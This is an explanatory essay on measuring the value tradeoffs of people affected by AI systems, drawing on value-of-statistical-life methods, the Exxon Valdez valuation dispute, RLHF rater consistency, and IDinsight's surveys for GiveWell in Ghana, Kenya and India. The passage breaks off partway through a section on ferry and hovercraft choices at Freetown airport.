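# Eliciting the value tradeoffs of people affected by AI systems across cultures

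## Whose tradeoffs, and how they are measured

A program that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis gives each image a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a clinic sends the patient for further tests. A lower threshold leaves fewer sick people untreated but sends more healthy people on a journey that costs them a bus fare and a day's wages. Every threshold therefore implies a tradeoff rate, which is how much of one good a person would give up for one more unit of another. Here, the rate is the number of wasted journeys accepted for each additional case caught. AI systems make many such tradeoffs, for example between speed and accuracy or between one group's safety and another's. Economists have spent decades working out how to measure the rates that ordinary people, including very poor people, would choose, and their methods and mistakes bear directly on AI.

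Four groups of people could set the rate. Designers build or commission the system, and they usually make the choice. Developers hire paid raters to judge a system's outputs. Users operate the system, like the nurse at the clinic's screen. Affected people are those whose lives the system's decisions change, whether or not they use it or were consulted. At the clinic, they are the patients and the relatives whom an untreated patient may infect. The groups can overlap, as when someone asks a chatbot about their own rash. In the X-ray case they hardly do, because the nurse loses no wages over a false alarm and the patient may never see the score.

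The tradeoffs are harder to find in language models, the systems behind chatbots, because no one sets a threshold. A model first learns to predict text, and developers then adjust it using human ratings. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes four steps in the usual method, reinforcement learning with human feedback. Raters rank several outputs; the developer combines the rankings where raters disagree; a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the combined ranking; and the developer tunes the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers also write principles, sometimes called a constitution, and train the model to follow them.

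Principles reflect the views of whoever wrote them. Whether ratings are more democratic depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may be an extension of the designers, answering as the designers would, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, like a small legislature. In Coyne's view, this requires at least that the raters are a random or representative sample of the public and that the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the company's own sample answers is treating them as an extension, however it describes them publicly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) offers some evidence of the result, finding that reward models were poorly aligned with the opinions of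 several demographic groups.

*Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology* (Wein, July 2026) argues that research could fill this gap but that hardly anyone has asked for it. One review had counted 84 AI ethics frameworks by 2019, and Wein says all such frameworks reflect the moral views of the people who wrote them. Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia have since published national frameworks. Wein imagines a Kenyan civil servant who must recommend either domestic data centres, for sovereignty, or more basic infrastructure and rented foreign computing. The official has no data on the views citizens hold about this choice.

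Wein's model for doing better is a survey that the research organisation IDinsight ran for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which asked poor households in Ghana and Kenya to weigh lives against income. GiveWell used the answers in its calculations for dividing up its money, so they could affect what it funded. Wein wants the same for AI. Researchers would start asking people what kind of AI health system they want, and on what terms, before engineers fix the design, and would keep asking. IDinsight published the essay on its blog and does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Wein grants that data are only one part of a democratic process. Some philosophers object that preferences are the wrong target for AI altogether, but a more practical question to address first is whether people's answers to such questions measure anything.

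### The value of a statistical life

The tradeoff that economists have studied hardest is money against the risk of death. Suppose a person would pay at most $50 for a safer stove that cuts their chance of dying this year by 1 in 1,000. The $50 is their willingness to pay, the most they would give for the benefit. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is that sum divided by the size of the cut in risk:

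VSL = $50 ÷ (1/1,000) = $50,000

If 1,000 such people each buy a stove, they spend $50,000 in total and prevent, on average, one death among them. The life saved is called "statistical" because nobody knows whose it is.

The name is misleading. The $50,000 is a rate for small changes in risk, scaled up, not the price at which the person would agree to die. Li, an economist at IDinsight, warns against reading it as the value of saving a life with certainty. Someone willing to pay $50 for the stove may never have $50,000. What a person can afford also limits their willingness to pay, so a low VSL may reflect poverty rather than how much the person wants to live. Governments still use the figure because speed limits and pollution rules also reduce risk slightly for many people.

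Researchers can estimate the $50 from two kinds of evidence. They infer revealed preferences from choices with real consequences, such as the extra pay for which workers take dangerous jobs or the price drivers pay for an airbag. They infer stated preferences from answers to hypothetical questions. Li considers the use of real choices the main advantage of revealed preferences, but the calculation assumes people know the risks they are choosing between, and researchers often cannot check this. Li mentions a study in Taiwan that did check and found evidence of mistaken beliefs. A more serious problem for AI is the lack of choices to study, since patients at the X-ray clinic, for example, have never had the chance to buy a lower threshold. For most systems that do not exist yet, or that people cannot refuse, researchers can only ask hypothetical questions.

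### Contingent valuation and choice experiments

Contingent valuation is the more direct of the two main survey methods. Researchers describe a benefit that people can't buy and ask respondents what they would pay for it. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe the method as a way to create the missing market, with values that are "contingent" on the scenario in the survey.

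Researchers took thirty years to settle on how to ask people what they would pay. According to *Constructing markets* (Banzhaf, 2016), a history of the method, the economist Robert Davis first applied it in 1963. He asked visitors to the Maine woods whether they would still have come if the trip had cost a certain amount more, and raised the amount until they said no. Later researchers found that the opening figure pulled the final one towards it. Asking "how much would you pay?" worked no better, since most people have no idea. By the 1990s the field had converged on a single yes-or-no question at a fixed price, with different prices for different respondents. Respondents don't have to invent a number, and the researcher can see how support falls as the price rises. If respondents believe that the survey may influence a real decision, and that the government could make them pay, it is in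 their interest to answer truthfully. However, a single yes or no tells the researcher very little about each person. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) note that the format still dominates the field and that the resulting estimates can be imprecise and unreliable.

A choice experiment comes at the tradeoff sideways. The respondent sees two or more options, each with several features, picks one, and then does it again with different options. Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021), in *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, recommend the method to developers who must decide which language tools to build for a community, and they trace it to an assumption called random utility. On this assumption the appeal of an option has two parts. One part, V, depends on the features the researcher can see. The other is random, and covers whatever the researcher cannot see, including the respondent's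 mood. V is a weighted sum:

V = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + ...

Under a standard assumption about the random part, the probability that a person picks option A over option B follows the logit formula:

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

When V_A and V_B are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. As V_A rises above V_B, the probability approaches one but never reaches it, so the model allows for an occasional choice of B. The researcher collects many choices and uses a computer to find the weights that make those choices most likely.

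The X-ray program can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Each option has two features, missed cases and needless referrals, both counted per 1,000 people screened. Suppose the estimated weights are −0.2 for each missed case and −0.01 for each needless referral. Program A misses 4 cases and refers 100 healthy people for tests. Program B misses 8 cases and refers 40 healthy people.

V_A = (−0.2 × 4) + (−0.01 × 100) = −1.8

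V_B = (−0.2 × 8) + (−0.01 × 40) = −2.0

P(A) = exp(−1.8) / (exp(−1.8) + exp(−2.0)) ≈ 0.55

So about 55 per cent of choices should go to A. The ratio of the weights, 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20, is more useful. It is the tradeoff rate, meaning that one missed case lowers V by as much as twenty needless referrals do. Program A avoids 4 missed cases with only 60 extra referrals, or fifteen per case, so it is the more likely choice. At 120 referrals, A would lose its advantage and choices should split evenly between the two programs.

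If one of the features is a price, the same division gives willingness to pay. Suppose the weight on each extra 1-in-1,000 risk of death is −1 and the weight on each dollar is −0.02. Dividing the first by the second gives $50 for a 1-in-1,000 cut in risk, so the VSL is again $50,000. The ratio is also safer to interpret than the weights, because if people choose more erratically, all the weights shrink by the same proportion and the ratio doesn't change.

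The simple form of the formula assumes that everyone has the same weights and that the random part of one option is unrelated to that of another. The second assumption fails when two options are nearly identical. Mukhija and colleagues warn that the weights will be misleading if a feature the survey left out is influencing people's choices. More flexible versions of the formula address some of these problems, but none can show whether a respondent would choose the same way in real life.

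### The Exxon Valdez survey

Economists learned to distrust surveys of this sort largely through one dispute. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. Few people ever went there, and one estimate put the lost recreation at $4 million (Carson, 2012, *Contingent Valuation*). But many Americans who would never see the sound might have paid something to keep it clean, and that kind of value can't be observed in anyone's behaviour. With a lawsuit coming, the state of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation survey.

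Carson and colleagues spent eighteen months developing the questionnaire, using focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a national sample of homes and spent almost half of each forty-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another by using escort ships. They asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost the household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, depending on the version of the questionnaire. The share who said yes fell from 67 per cent at $10 to 34 per cent at $120. The median household would pay about $30, which Carson and colleagues multiplied by the number of English-speaking households to get a total of $2.8 billion.

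When the researchers had a choice of method, they chose the one that would lower the total. They showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a no. Using the median instead of the mean lowered the total more than either of these choices. A minority of households would pay a great deal, which pulls the mean well above the median, and one estimate using the mean from the same interviews is $7.19 billion. The survey was never tested in court because Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in damages. The company spent over $2 billion more on response and restoration.

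Economists debated it instead. Exxon had paid for research into the flaws of contingent valuation, and presented it at a 1992 conference that Banzhaf describes as infamous for bad feeling. In the best-known study, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds would die, another 20,000, and the third 200,000. The groups offered about the same amount.

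This was a scope test, which checks whether people value a larger benefit more than a smaller one, ideally in proportion. Failing it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a tradeoff rate. If people would pay $50 to cut a risk by 1 in 1,000, and the same $50 to cut it by 2 in 1,000, their VSL is $50,000 or $25,000 depending on which question the researcher asked. Carson, who led the Alaska survey, replies that people filled in the bird study's form at a shopping mall, and that it told them the deaths came to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. An ecologist might have considered all three losses minor. A later study in a similar setting compared 1 per cent of the birds with 10 per cent and found a sizeable difference. Carson also lists thirty other tests in which people paid more for more.

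This refutes the claim that survey answers are never sensitive to scope, but it does not show that they change in proportion to it. Carson thinks strict proportionality is too much to ask, since a second unit of a good is usually worth less than the first. Carson also concedes that respondents often understand small probabilities poorly, which is a problem for VSL estimates because they depend on how people value small changes in the risk of death.

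The dispute was also about hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when it counts. Carson cites a review of experiments in which some subjects had to pay and others only imagined paying. In the median comparison, the imagined payments were 1.35 times the real ones, and a few very large gaps made the average higher. But in 616 comparisons between contingent valuation and revealed preference, mostly for things like recreation where both are possible, the survey values averaged 0.89 of the revealed ones. The bias seems to depend on whether respondents think their answers will have any effect. Warning them about it does not reliably remove it. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, examined twelve studies that tested such a warning; three found that it worked and four had mixed results.

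Framing effects are changes in people's answers caused by wording when the facts stay the same. For example, more people choose a treatment when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent death rate. In valuation surveys, the notorious case is the gap between what people would pay to gain something and what they would accept to lose it. Standard theory seemed to predict similar sums, but Banzhaf reports studies in which people wanted four to sixteen times as much to lose something as they would pay to gain it. Carson argues that surveys are not to blame, because gaps of similar size appear when real money changes hands. Even if that is right, anyone who needs a single number still has to choose which question to ask. A survey could ask patients what they would pay for a doctor to take a second look at their X-ray, or what they would accept to go without it.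 The choice depends on whether they were entitled to the doctor in the first place, which no survey can settle.

NOAA, the US government's oceans agency, appointed a panel under the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the matter. In 1993 the panel concluded that a well-conducted survey could be a starting point for a court assessing damages if it followed strict guidelines, including passing a scope test. The critics were not persuaded. In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) concluded that respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly", and that having no number is better than having a number obtained this way. He wants surveys to pass a harder test, in which the value of one good, plus the value of a second to people who already have the first, equals the value of the two together. Carson answers that people fail that test even when the goods are coffee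 and pizza. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) replied to Hausman by arguing only that the debate is still open.

Both camps had a stake, since Alaska paid for one set of studies and Exxon for much of the other. Still, they agree on more than their tone suggests, and neither defends a cheap, quick questionnaire about something people have never considered. Carson's case depends on long interviews, a believable tax and a yes-or-no vote that respondents think may count.

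Ratings of AI outputs closely resemble the quick questionnaire. The University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, a blog post for survey designers, says that stated preferences shift with superficial changes to a question and respond too little to changes of substance, and that human feedback for AI comes from the same sort of task. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in two public sets of ratings. One rater had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version of much the same request.

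Those are the extreme cases. When Ghafouri and colleagues judged two prompts to mean the same thing, raters scored them within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time, though this comparison uses only a few pairs of prompts. Developers have more reason to worry that the errors did not cancel out. The less consistent raters also tended to see less harm, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained without those raters would behave better.

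## Asking poor households in Ghana, Kenya and India to weigh lives against income

The survey that Wein holds up as a model arose from GiveWell's need to choose between charities that do different kinds of good, such as supplying malaria medicine or giving poor families cash. GiveWell compares them using moral weights, which are numbers for how much one outcome, such as averting a death, counts relative to another, such as raising income. One unit is the good done by doubling one person's consumption for a year. Until 2019 the weights came from GiveWell's staff. In August of that year, their median answers put averting the death of a child under five at 48 units and the death of anyone older at 85. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), the staff had read philosophy and studies from rich countries, but knew of no study that had asked people in sub-Saharan Africa to trade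 money against the risk of death.

In 2018, IDinsight tested over fifteen ways of asking people to weigh lives against income, according to its *Measuring people's preferences*. One method inferred people's preferences from what they would pay for real health products, but they quoted the market price of products they knew and distrusted the ones they didn't. Another used hypothetical questions, but in *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*, GiveWell described the answers as "highly sensitive" to how interviewers framed the questions. GiveWell still paid $474,374 for a full survey, and warned that the results might not be reliable.

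Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* that interviewers worked in Migori and Kilifi in Kenya and in Karaga and Jirapa in Ghana between May and September 2019. The researchers picked these areas because many people there are poor and many young children die, and because the four differ in geography and religion. In each area they drew communities at random, about four-fifths of them rural. Local leaders ranked households by wealth, and the researchers checked the ranking with a short poverty questionnaire. The researchers were looking for people like those whom GiveWell's charities serve, so the results don't represent Ghanaians or Kenyans in general.

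Ninety-four per cent of the people approached agreed to take part and finished. The main analysis covers 1,820 people from poor households, who lived on about $329 a year each. The share who could read and write was 68 per cent in Kenya and 19 per cent in Ghana.

### Paying for a smaller risk of death

Someone unfamiliar with probability can't say how much a 5 in 1,000 reduction in risk is worth to them, so the interviewers taught probability first. They began with a lottery, since almost everyone had some sense of chance from lotteries or coin tosses. They moved on to two roads with different accident rates, and then to the risk of dying from an illness within ten years. Coloured grids showed each risk out of 1,000. After each step the interviewer asked a test question and, if the answer was wrong, explained again up to twice.

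Interviewers then described an imaginary disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people in the village over the next ten years. A new medicine would lower the risk to 15 in 1,000, but the public clinic didn't have it, so people would have to buy it themselves. The interviewers asked respondents for the most they would pay. A printed card listed possible prices, but interviewers accepted any figure because the card had not worked in pilots with people who couldn't read. They asked first for a sum to pay today, then for one spread over ten years in monthly or yearly instalments, because few respondents could raise much cash at once. Respondents who looked after children also named a sum for one of them, chosen at random. To test framing, half of the Kenyans heard about a vaccine instead of a medicine. Everyone in Ghana heard "medicine" because the two local languages did not distinguish the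 words clearly enough.

For themselves, people offered $392.9 on average. Dividing by the cut in risk gives the VSL:

$392.9 ÷ (5/1,000) ≈ $78,600

These dollars are adjusted for lower local prices. In ordinary dollars, IDinsight's original estimate for anyone aged five or over was about $34,000. Over the ten years, $392.9 is $39 a year, or about 5 per cent of what a person in the sample consumed. The VSL for children under five was higher, at $93,029. Both VSLs are higher than most extrapolations from rich countries.

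Individual answers varied widely. Men and richer people tended to offer more, but all the characteristics the researchers recorded, including region and religion, together explained only 5 per cent of the variation. IDinsight reported to GiveWell that, even with instalments, some respondents named whatever they could afford and others named the usual price of medicine. Some said they would pay less for a child because children's medicine is cheaper.

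The estimate of $78,600 is based on only 62.9 per cent of the sample. Redfern and colleagues dropped anyone who still got a basic question wrong after an explanation, or who at first misjudged which of two people was more likely to die. They also dropped those who preferred the weaker of two medicines at the same price, or offered more money for it than for the stronger one. The pass rate was 72.1 per cent in Ghana but only 53.7 per cent in Kenya, even though far more people could read in Kenya. With everyone included, the VSL would have been $99,869, over a quarter higher.

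Even this screen did not require people to compare risks on different scales. GiveWell reports that when interviewers asked whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the greater risk of dying on a road, 34 per cent answered correctly the first time, a lower score than guessing would have produced. In an appendix, Redfern and colleagues give 84 per cent for this question and 34 per cent for another, about three vaccines. The two figures must have been swapped, because the same paper reports that 58 per cent of people answered the vaccine question and three others all correctly at the first try. A pilot had shown the same pattern on the road question. IDinsight's *Responses to GiveWell Questions* (2019) attributes this to the question being unintuitive, which biases people without the mathematics towards the wrong answer. After up to two explanations, 91.5 per cent got it right.

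As a scope test, each respondent priced two medicines in random order, one cutting the risk of death by 5 in 1,000 and the other by 10 in 1,000. Seventy per cent offered strictly more for the stronger one. But someone who has already priced the weaker medicine can see that the stronger one ought to cost more, so a tougher comparison uses only each person's first answer. On average, people asked first about the weaker medicine offered $452, and those asked first about the stronger one offered $668. This passes the weak scope test, which requires only that people offer more for a larger benefit, but fails the strong one, because offers rose by only 48 per cent when the benefit doubled. The resulting VSL is $90,453 for the weaker medicine and $66,795 for the stronger one. Without the comprehension screen, which removed people whose answers went in the wrong direction, the difference between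 the average offers shrinks to 18 per cent.

A range from $67,000 to $90,000 might be tolerable for many purposes, but it comes from two risks that differ only by a factor of two. In a 2018 field test with 94 people, IDinsight made the vaccine thirty times as effective and willingness to pay only about doubled, which cut the implied value of a statistical life to about a fifteenth. IDinsight had chosen a risk of 5 in 1,000 to match other studies. GiveWell concluded that a survey built around much larger risks would probably have found a much lower value of life.

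### Choosing for the community

In the second method, which Redfern and colleagues call a policy choice experiment, respondents act as a decision-maker for their community and choose between two programs. This method avoids small probabilities and doesn't depend on what the respondent can afford. In one sample question, program A saves six children under five and gives $1,000 to each of five families, while program B saves five children and gives $1,000 to each of ten families. Respondents made three such choices, with transfers to up to 105 families. If they never switched programs, the interviewer offered 1,000 transfers and then 10,000.

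Redfern and colleagues give the size of the transfer as $100 in the table that sets out the design and as $1,000 everywhere else. The larger figure is right, because the sample question uses it and GiveWell reports a top offer of $10 million, which is 10,000 transfers of $1,000. With transfers of $100, a life worth 91 transfers would be worth $9,100 instead of $91,000.

People coped better with this format. When one program was better in every respect, 95.3 per cent chose it, and 92.1 per cent gave the same answer when a question was repeated. Both checks were passed by 88.4 per cent. The researchers then fitted the logit formula, assuming that everyone had the same weights, and divided the weight on a life by the weight on a transfer. By this calculation, saving one child under five equaled 91.1 transfers. The figure was 14.5 for Kenya alone and 200.9 for Ghana alone.

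The standard errors, 67.2 for Kenya and 1,352.4 for Ghana, are too large to support a cultural difference in which Ghanaians value a child's life fourteen times as highly as Kenyans do. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so Kenya's runs from below zero to about 146 transfers and Ghana's from below zero to more than 2,800. The estimates are imprecise because calculating them involves dividing by the weight people put on cash. When many people choose the life-saving program regardless of the cash on the other side, that weight is close to zero, and small changes in the data change the result greatly. Ghana's 200.9 is also far outside the range of offers that the researchers used to fit the model, since they left out the extreme ones.

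Other choices concerned age. For example, one program might save 300 children under five and the other 500 adults aged 19 to 40. With a child under five counted as 1, the model's estimates were 0.79 for a person aged 5 to 18, 0.11 for a person aged 19 to 40, and −0.71 for a person over 40. Taken literally, the last figure means that saving 100 people over 40 would do enough harm to cancel out saving 71 children under five. In Ghana, the estimate for a person over 40 was −1.52.

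The negative weight for people over 40 probably comes from the model. Even if the weight were zero, the random part of the formula would still give a program for them a fair share of choices. If respondents reject that program nearly every time, even when it saves far more people, the model can fit their choices only with a negative weight. IDinsight also warned GiveWell that such one-sided choices may give the model too little information, and a smaller test with different questions found a positive value for people over 40.

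Redfern and colleagues report that none of the people they interviewed argued against older lives as such, though some came close. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) describes a man it calls Attah, a 52-year-old farmer in Jirapa who lived with his 92-year-old mother. He said that even people in their fifties were close to the grave and that the elderly "take more than they provide", but he credited older people with looking after the young.

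Relative to younger adults, people over 40 valued their own lives more highly than the model's results suggest. Their willingness to pay implied a VSL of $71,744, not far below the $83,715 for younger adults. The two methods also give different results for children. A child under five counted for 1.1 times as much as an adult under 40 when measured by willingness to pay, and nine times as much in the policy choice experiment. Redfern and colleagues think the strong preference for the young is real and that willingness to pay fails to capture it. That is plausible, because people can value their own life highly at 60 and still believe that a village should save its children first. Anyone using such data has to decide whether to ask people what they want for themselves or what policy they think is right.

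### People who never switch

In the choices between lives and cash, 37.8 per cent of respondents picked the program that saved more children at every offer, even when the alternative was 10,000 cash transfers. Researchers call such people never-switchers. They made up 23.8 per cent of the sample in Kenya and 52.1 per cent in Ghana. Another 8 per cent of all respondents always chose the cash. The remaining 54 per cent switched between the two, about half of them at $30,000 or less per life.

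A switch sets limits on a person's tradeoff rate. Someone who would give up 25 transfers to save one more child, but not 45, values that child at between $25,000 and $45,000. A never-switcher supplies only the lower limit. Suppose that in a group of 100 people with these proportions, the 54 switchers all value a life at $30,000, the 8 who always took cash value it at nothing, and the 38 never-switchers value it at exactly $10 million, the least that fits their answers. The average is then:

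(54 × $30,000 + 8 × $0 + 38 × $10,000,000) ÷ 100 ≈ $3.8 million

If the never-switchers' real figure is $100 million, the average becomes $38 million, and if no sum would move them, there is no average. The published $91,100 avoids this problem only because the model leaves out the extreme offers and assumes a single rate for everyone, so steady refusal is treated as random variation around that rate. The median is less sensitive to the never-switchers' figure. It is below $10 million across the whole sample, where the middle person is a switcher, but in Ghana the middle person is a never-switcher, so the median is known only to be above $10 million. A survey about the X-ray program could have the same problem if patients refused to accept one more missed case to avoid any number of wasted journeys.

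How an analyst should treat these people depends on why they refused. If they misunderstood the question, it may be reasonable to drop them. If they understood it but didn't believe part of the scenario, the researchers need a better scenario. But some may refuse because they hold a principle that forbids the trade. In that case the refusal is their preference, and no tradeoff rate can express it.

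Simple confusion is the least likely explanation, given how many respondents passed the checks. But those who passed may still have been unable to take seriously an offer as extreme as giving money to 10,000 families, since few villages have that many.

IDinsight also held 47 interviews, averaging ninety minutes, in which people often appealed to principle. A woman in Migori said that life "cannot be valued using cash", and others spoke of a religious duty to care for life. People also often expressed distrust. Patience, a 49-year-old in Jirapa, expected families to spend the money on alcohol and food, and said "Even I wouldn't be disciplined". Redfern and colleagues found that some of the never-switchers had the same doubt about how people would hand out or use the cash. A refusal based on this doubt reflects the person's opinion of cash programs and is weak evidence of how they value money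 that a family spends well.

Patience also had a third kind of reason, which compared life and money on a single ten-rung ladder of life satisfaction. She put her family on rung 3. She thought a $1,000 grant for a small business would lift them to rung 4, and help that lowered her child's risk of dying would lift them to rung 5, because a healthy child would later work and support the household.

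Ali, a night guard in Kilifi, would instead have put $10,000 into cash before mosquito nets, saying that poverty "is a disease that is worse than malaria". Yet when the interviewer described one sick child in a poor family, he chose to save the child over helping the rest of the family, and he did the same when the sick person was an adult. His own twelve-year-old daughter had died the year before. IDinsight picked these people because they explained themselves at length, so their stories can't show how common each reason is. But Ali's answers do show that the same person can put reducing poverty first when choosing between programs and saving a life first when considering one patient.

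Of the survey's 1,820 respondents, 1,791 named the most they would pay for medicine to reduce their own risk, and 685 never switched, refusing to trade a child's life for $10 million. At least 656 people therefore did both. Their answers are not necessarily inconsistent, since nobody can pay more than they have, and people who would never sell a life still take small risks every day. The overlap suggests that they refuse to trade a definite number of lives for money but will put a price on a small change in risk.

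### The 2025 pilots

In January 2025, GiveWell made a $299,083 grant to revisit the problem. *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* explains that GiveWell's weights depend heavily on how it treats never-switchers, and that people might also have given answers they thought would look virtuous. IDinsight ran qualitative pilots in Homa Bay, Kenya, in March, then larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, Uttar Pradesh, India, in May and June. The plan was for about 100 people in each country.

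*Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* lists the remedies IDinsight tried. To address comprehension problems, interviewers asked respondents to explain the scenario in their own words (a "teach-back") and to say how certain they were of their answers. To reduce hypothetical bias, they read out a warning about it (known as "cheap talk") and gave respondents time to think. Two further techniques were meant to give respondents a reason to be truthful. With the Bayesian truth serum, respondents answer and also predict how others will answer, and the scoring favours answers that turn out more common than predicted. With inferred valuation, respondents say what they think others would choose, and can earn a reward.

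None of this made answers more consistent than in 2019. Roughly a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said that no number of extra cash transfers would outweigh saving one more child's life, almost the same share as six years earlier. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* treats this similarity as support for the 2019 willingness-to-pay method, and reports that many people gave a moral commitment as their reason for refusing. The similarity makes random error an unlikely cause of the refusals, but a lasting bias could have produced the same result both times. The sample was also only about 100 people, so the true share could easily be a fifth or a third.

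The pilots also covered anaemia and family planning. In choice experiments between a program to combat childhood anaemia and one that gave cash, a large proportion of people would not name any number of transfers that would make them prefer the cash. Nearly everyone refused to name a number when the alternative to cash was access to contraception for a young woman who was not yet pregnant. The sanctity of life can't explain this, since nobody in the scenario would die. The design may partly explain it, because choosing the cash meant leaving the woman with no access to contraception at all. People may have been refusing to deny her something they thought she was entitled to.

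IDinsight had more success when it guided people to picture themselves in the situation before asking what they would pay for contraception. People engaged well, although answers about familiar goods can still drift towards the market price. For lives against income, IDinsight recommends keeping the contingent valuation questions from 2019. These produce usable numbers, but partly because a poor person's budget limits the answer. A respondent who thinks life is beyond price may still say $400 because that is all they have to spend. IDinsight also wants to try group discussion, which would at least let people object to the question.

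On its grant page, GiveWell had estimated a 70 per cent chance that it would fund a full follow-up survey and a 15 per cent chance that such a survey would change its ratio of lives to income by more than half. IDinsight says that GiveWell is preparing to add preference questions to upcoming surveys. There should be room for them, since GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026) describes contracts signed in July 2026 for an expected $6 million to $20 million of field surveys over three years, with IDinsight running one of the two teams.

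### What GiveWell did with the answers

IDinsight converted the 2019 results into moral weights by dividing each dollar value of a life by $286, the yearly consumption of a typical recipient of cash from GiveDirectly, one of the charities GiveWell assesses. Doubling that person's consumption for a year costs about $286, so a life valued at $40,763 has the same weight as 143 such doublings. The table compares the weights before and after the survey.

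| Source of the weights | Death averted, under five | Death averted, five and over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, policy choice experiment | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 (malaria deaths) | 116.9 | 83.1 |

The survey figures depend on the analysts' choices as well as on the answers. The figure of 167, for instance, leaves out the negative value for people over 40. Including it makes a child under five count 3.7 times as much as an older person instead of 1.9 times, and lowers the 167 to about 86, almost exactly the staff's earlier figure. Redfern and colleagues were open about such choices, and built a model in which GiveWell's staff could set how much to trust each method, and the survey as a whole, relative to earlier research.

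GiveWell moved towards the respondents' valuations, but its November weight of 100 is still below all four of the survey's figures. It chose round numbers to signal its uncertainty, and counted all deaths equally because many people would find that reasonable. GiveWell also said that independent arguments for giving health more weight had influenced the change, so it isn't possible to say how much of it the survey caused.

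In its next revision, GiveWell (2020) combined three sources to decide how to value saving people of different ages. The answers of about 70 of its largest donors received 60 per cent of the weight, and those of one staff member, whose views were near the staff median, received 10 per cent. The other 30 per cent went to years of life lost, a standard measure of how long a person would otherwise have lived. GiveWell used this measure partly for its own sake and partly as a substitute for the survey in Ghana and Kenya, because it found the survey's age data too erratic to use. Respondents had appeared to value children of seven and eight far above those of six and nine, which GiveWell suspected was due to chance in small samples. The people surveyed in Ghana and Kenya therefore had at most 30 per cent of the influence on the age values, and only through this substitute measure.

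The surveyed households had more influence on how GiveWell weighs lives against income. GiveWell did not ask the donors about this tradeoff and kept the average weight of a death averted at 100, which GiveWell (2025) traces to its analysis of the survey.

GiveWell held back because, as it wrote in 2020, "We don't really trust the results" as a coherent picture of people's preferences. The questions were very hard, and respondents may have wanted to look good. People in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine when the money is real, which GiveWell found hard to reconcile with the high value respondents placed on health. The interviews raised a similar doubt, because people describing a good or bad life talked much more about money and possessions than about health.

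GiveWell conceded that the many respondents who valued a life at more than $10 million might mean it, but called this "an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence" and said it did not help in allocating resources. Unlike the other complaints, the last would hold even if every respondent had understood the question perfectly. A funder with a fixed budget can't act on the view that nothing may be weighed against a life, so it has to decide whose view to use instead.

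GiveWell relied mostly on the donors' view of how the value of a life varies with age. It acknowledged that these donors, the vast majority of them men, knew little about the lives of the people its programs reach. It gave them the most weight because their answers seemed the most plausible and because they distinguished newborns from one-year-olds, which the survey had not asked about. The second reason is practical, and a better survey could remove it. The first is harder to defend, because the donors' answers closely resembled the staff member's, and giving more weight to answers GiveWell already finds plausible is unlikely to correct its mistakes.

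IDinsight says the survey led GiveWell to give more to health charities, but GiveWell said in 2019 that the new weights had made no major difference to the funding it recommended that year. The weights could matter more now. By 2025 GiveWell was calling its approach to moral weights unsatisfactory and had calculated the effect of doubling the value it places on consumption. A program that raises incomes and now scores six times as well as cash would score twelve times as well. A life-saving program that now scores ten times as well would also rise to twelve, because children who survive in better health earn more later.

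## Inferring the value of safety from what people do

GiveWell doubted the survey in Ghana and Kenya partly because the answers did not match how people actually spend money. Many economists prefer to study real choices. This is hard where there are few records of wages and purchases, but researchers have done it at an airport in Sierra Leone and at village springs in Kenya. Their estimates of the value of a life differ by a factor of several hundred.

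### Crossing the water to Freetown airport

Sierra Leone's international airport lies across a wide estuary from the capital, Freetown. There is no bridge, and driving around takes over six hours, so travellers cross by ferry, water taxi (a small boat), hovercraft or helicopter. *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2016) draws on interviews with 561 travellers at the landing points in 2012. The interviews also covered earlier crossings, which gave 1,793 trips to study. The paper estimates the risk of each kind of transport from accidents since 2005.

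| Transport | Ticket price | Total travel time | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | up to $2 | 100 minutes | 4.43 |
| Water taxi | $35–40 | 35 minutes | 2.55 |
| Hovercraft | $35–50 | 28 minutes | 3.88 |
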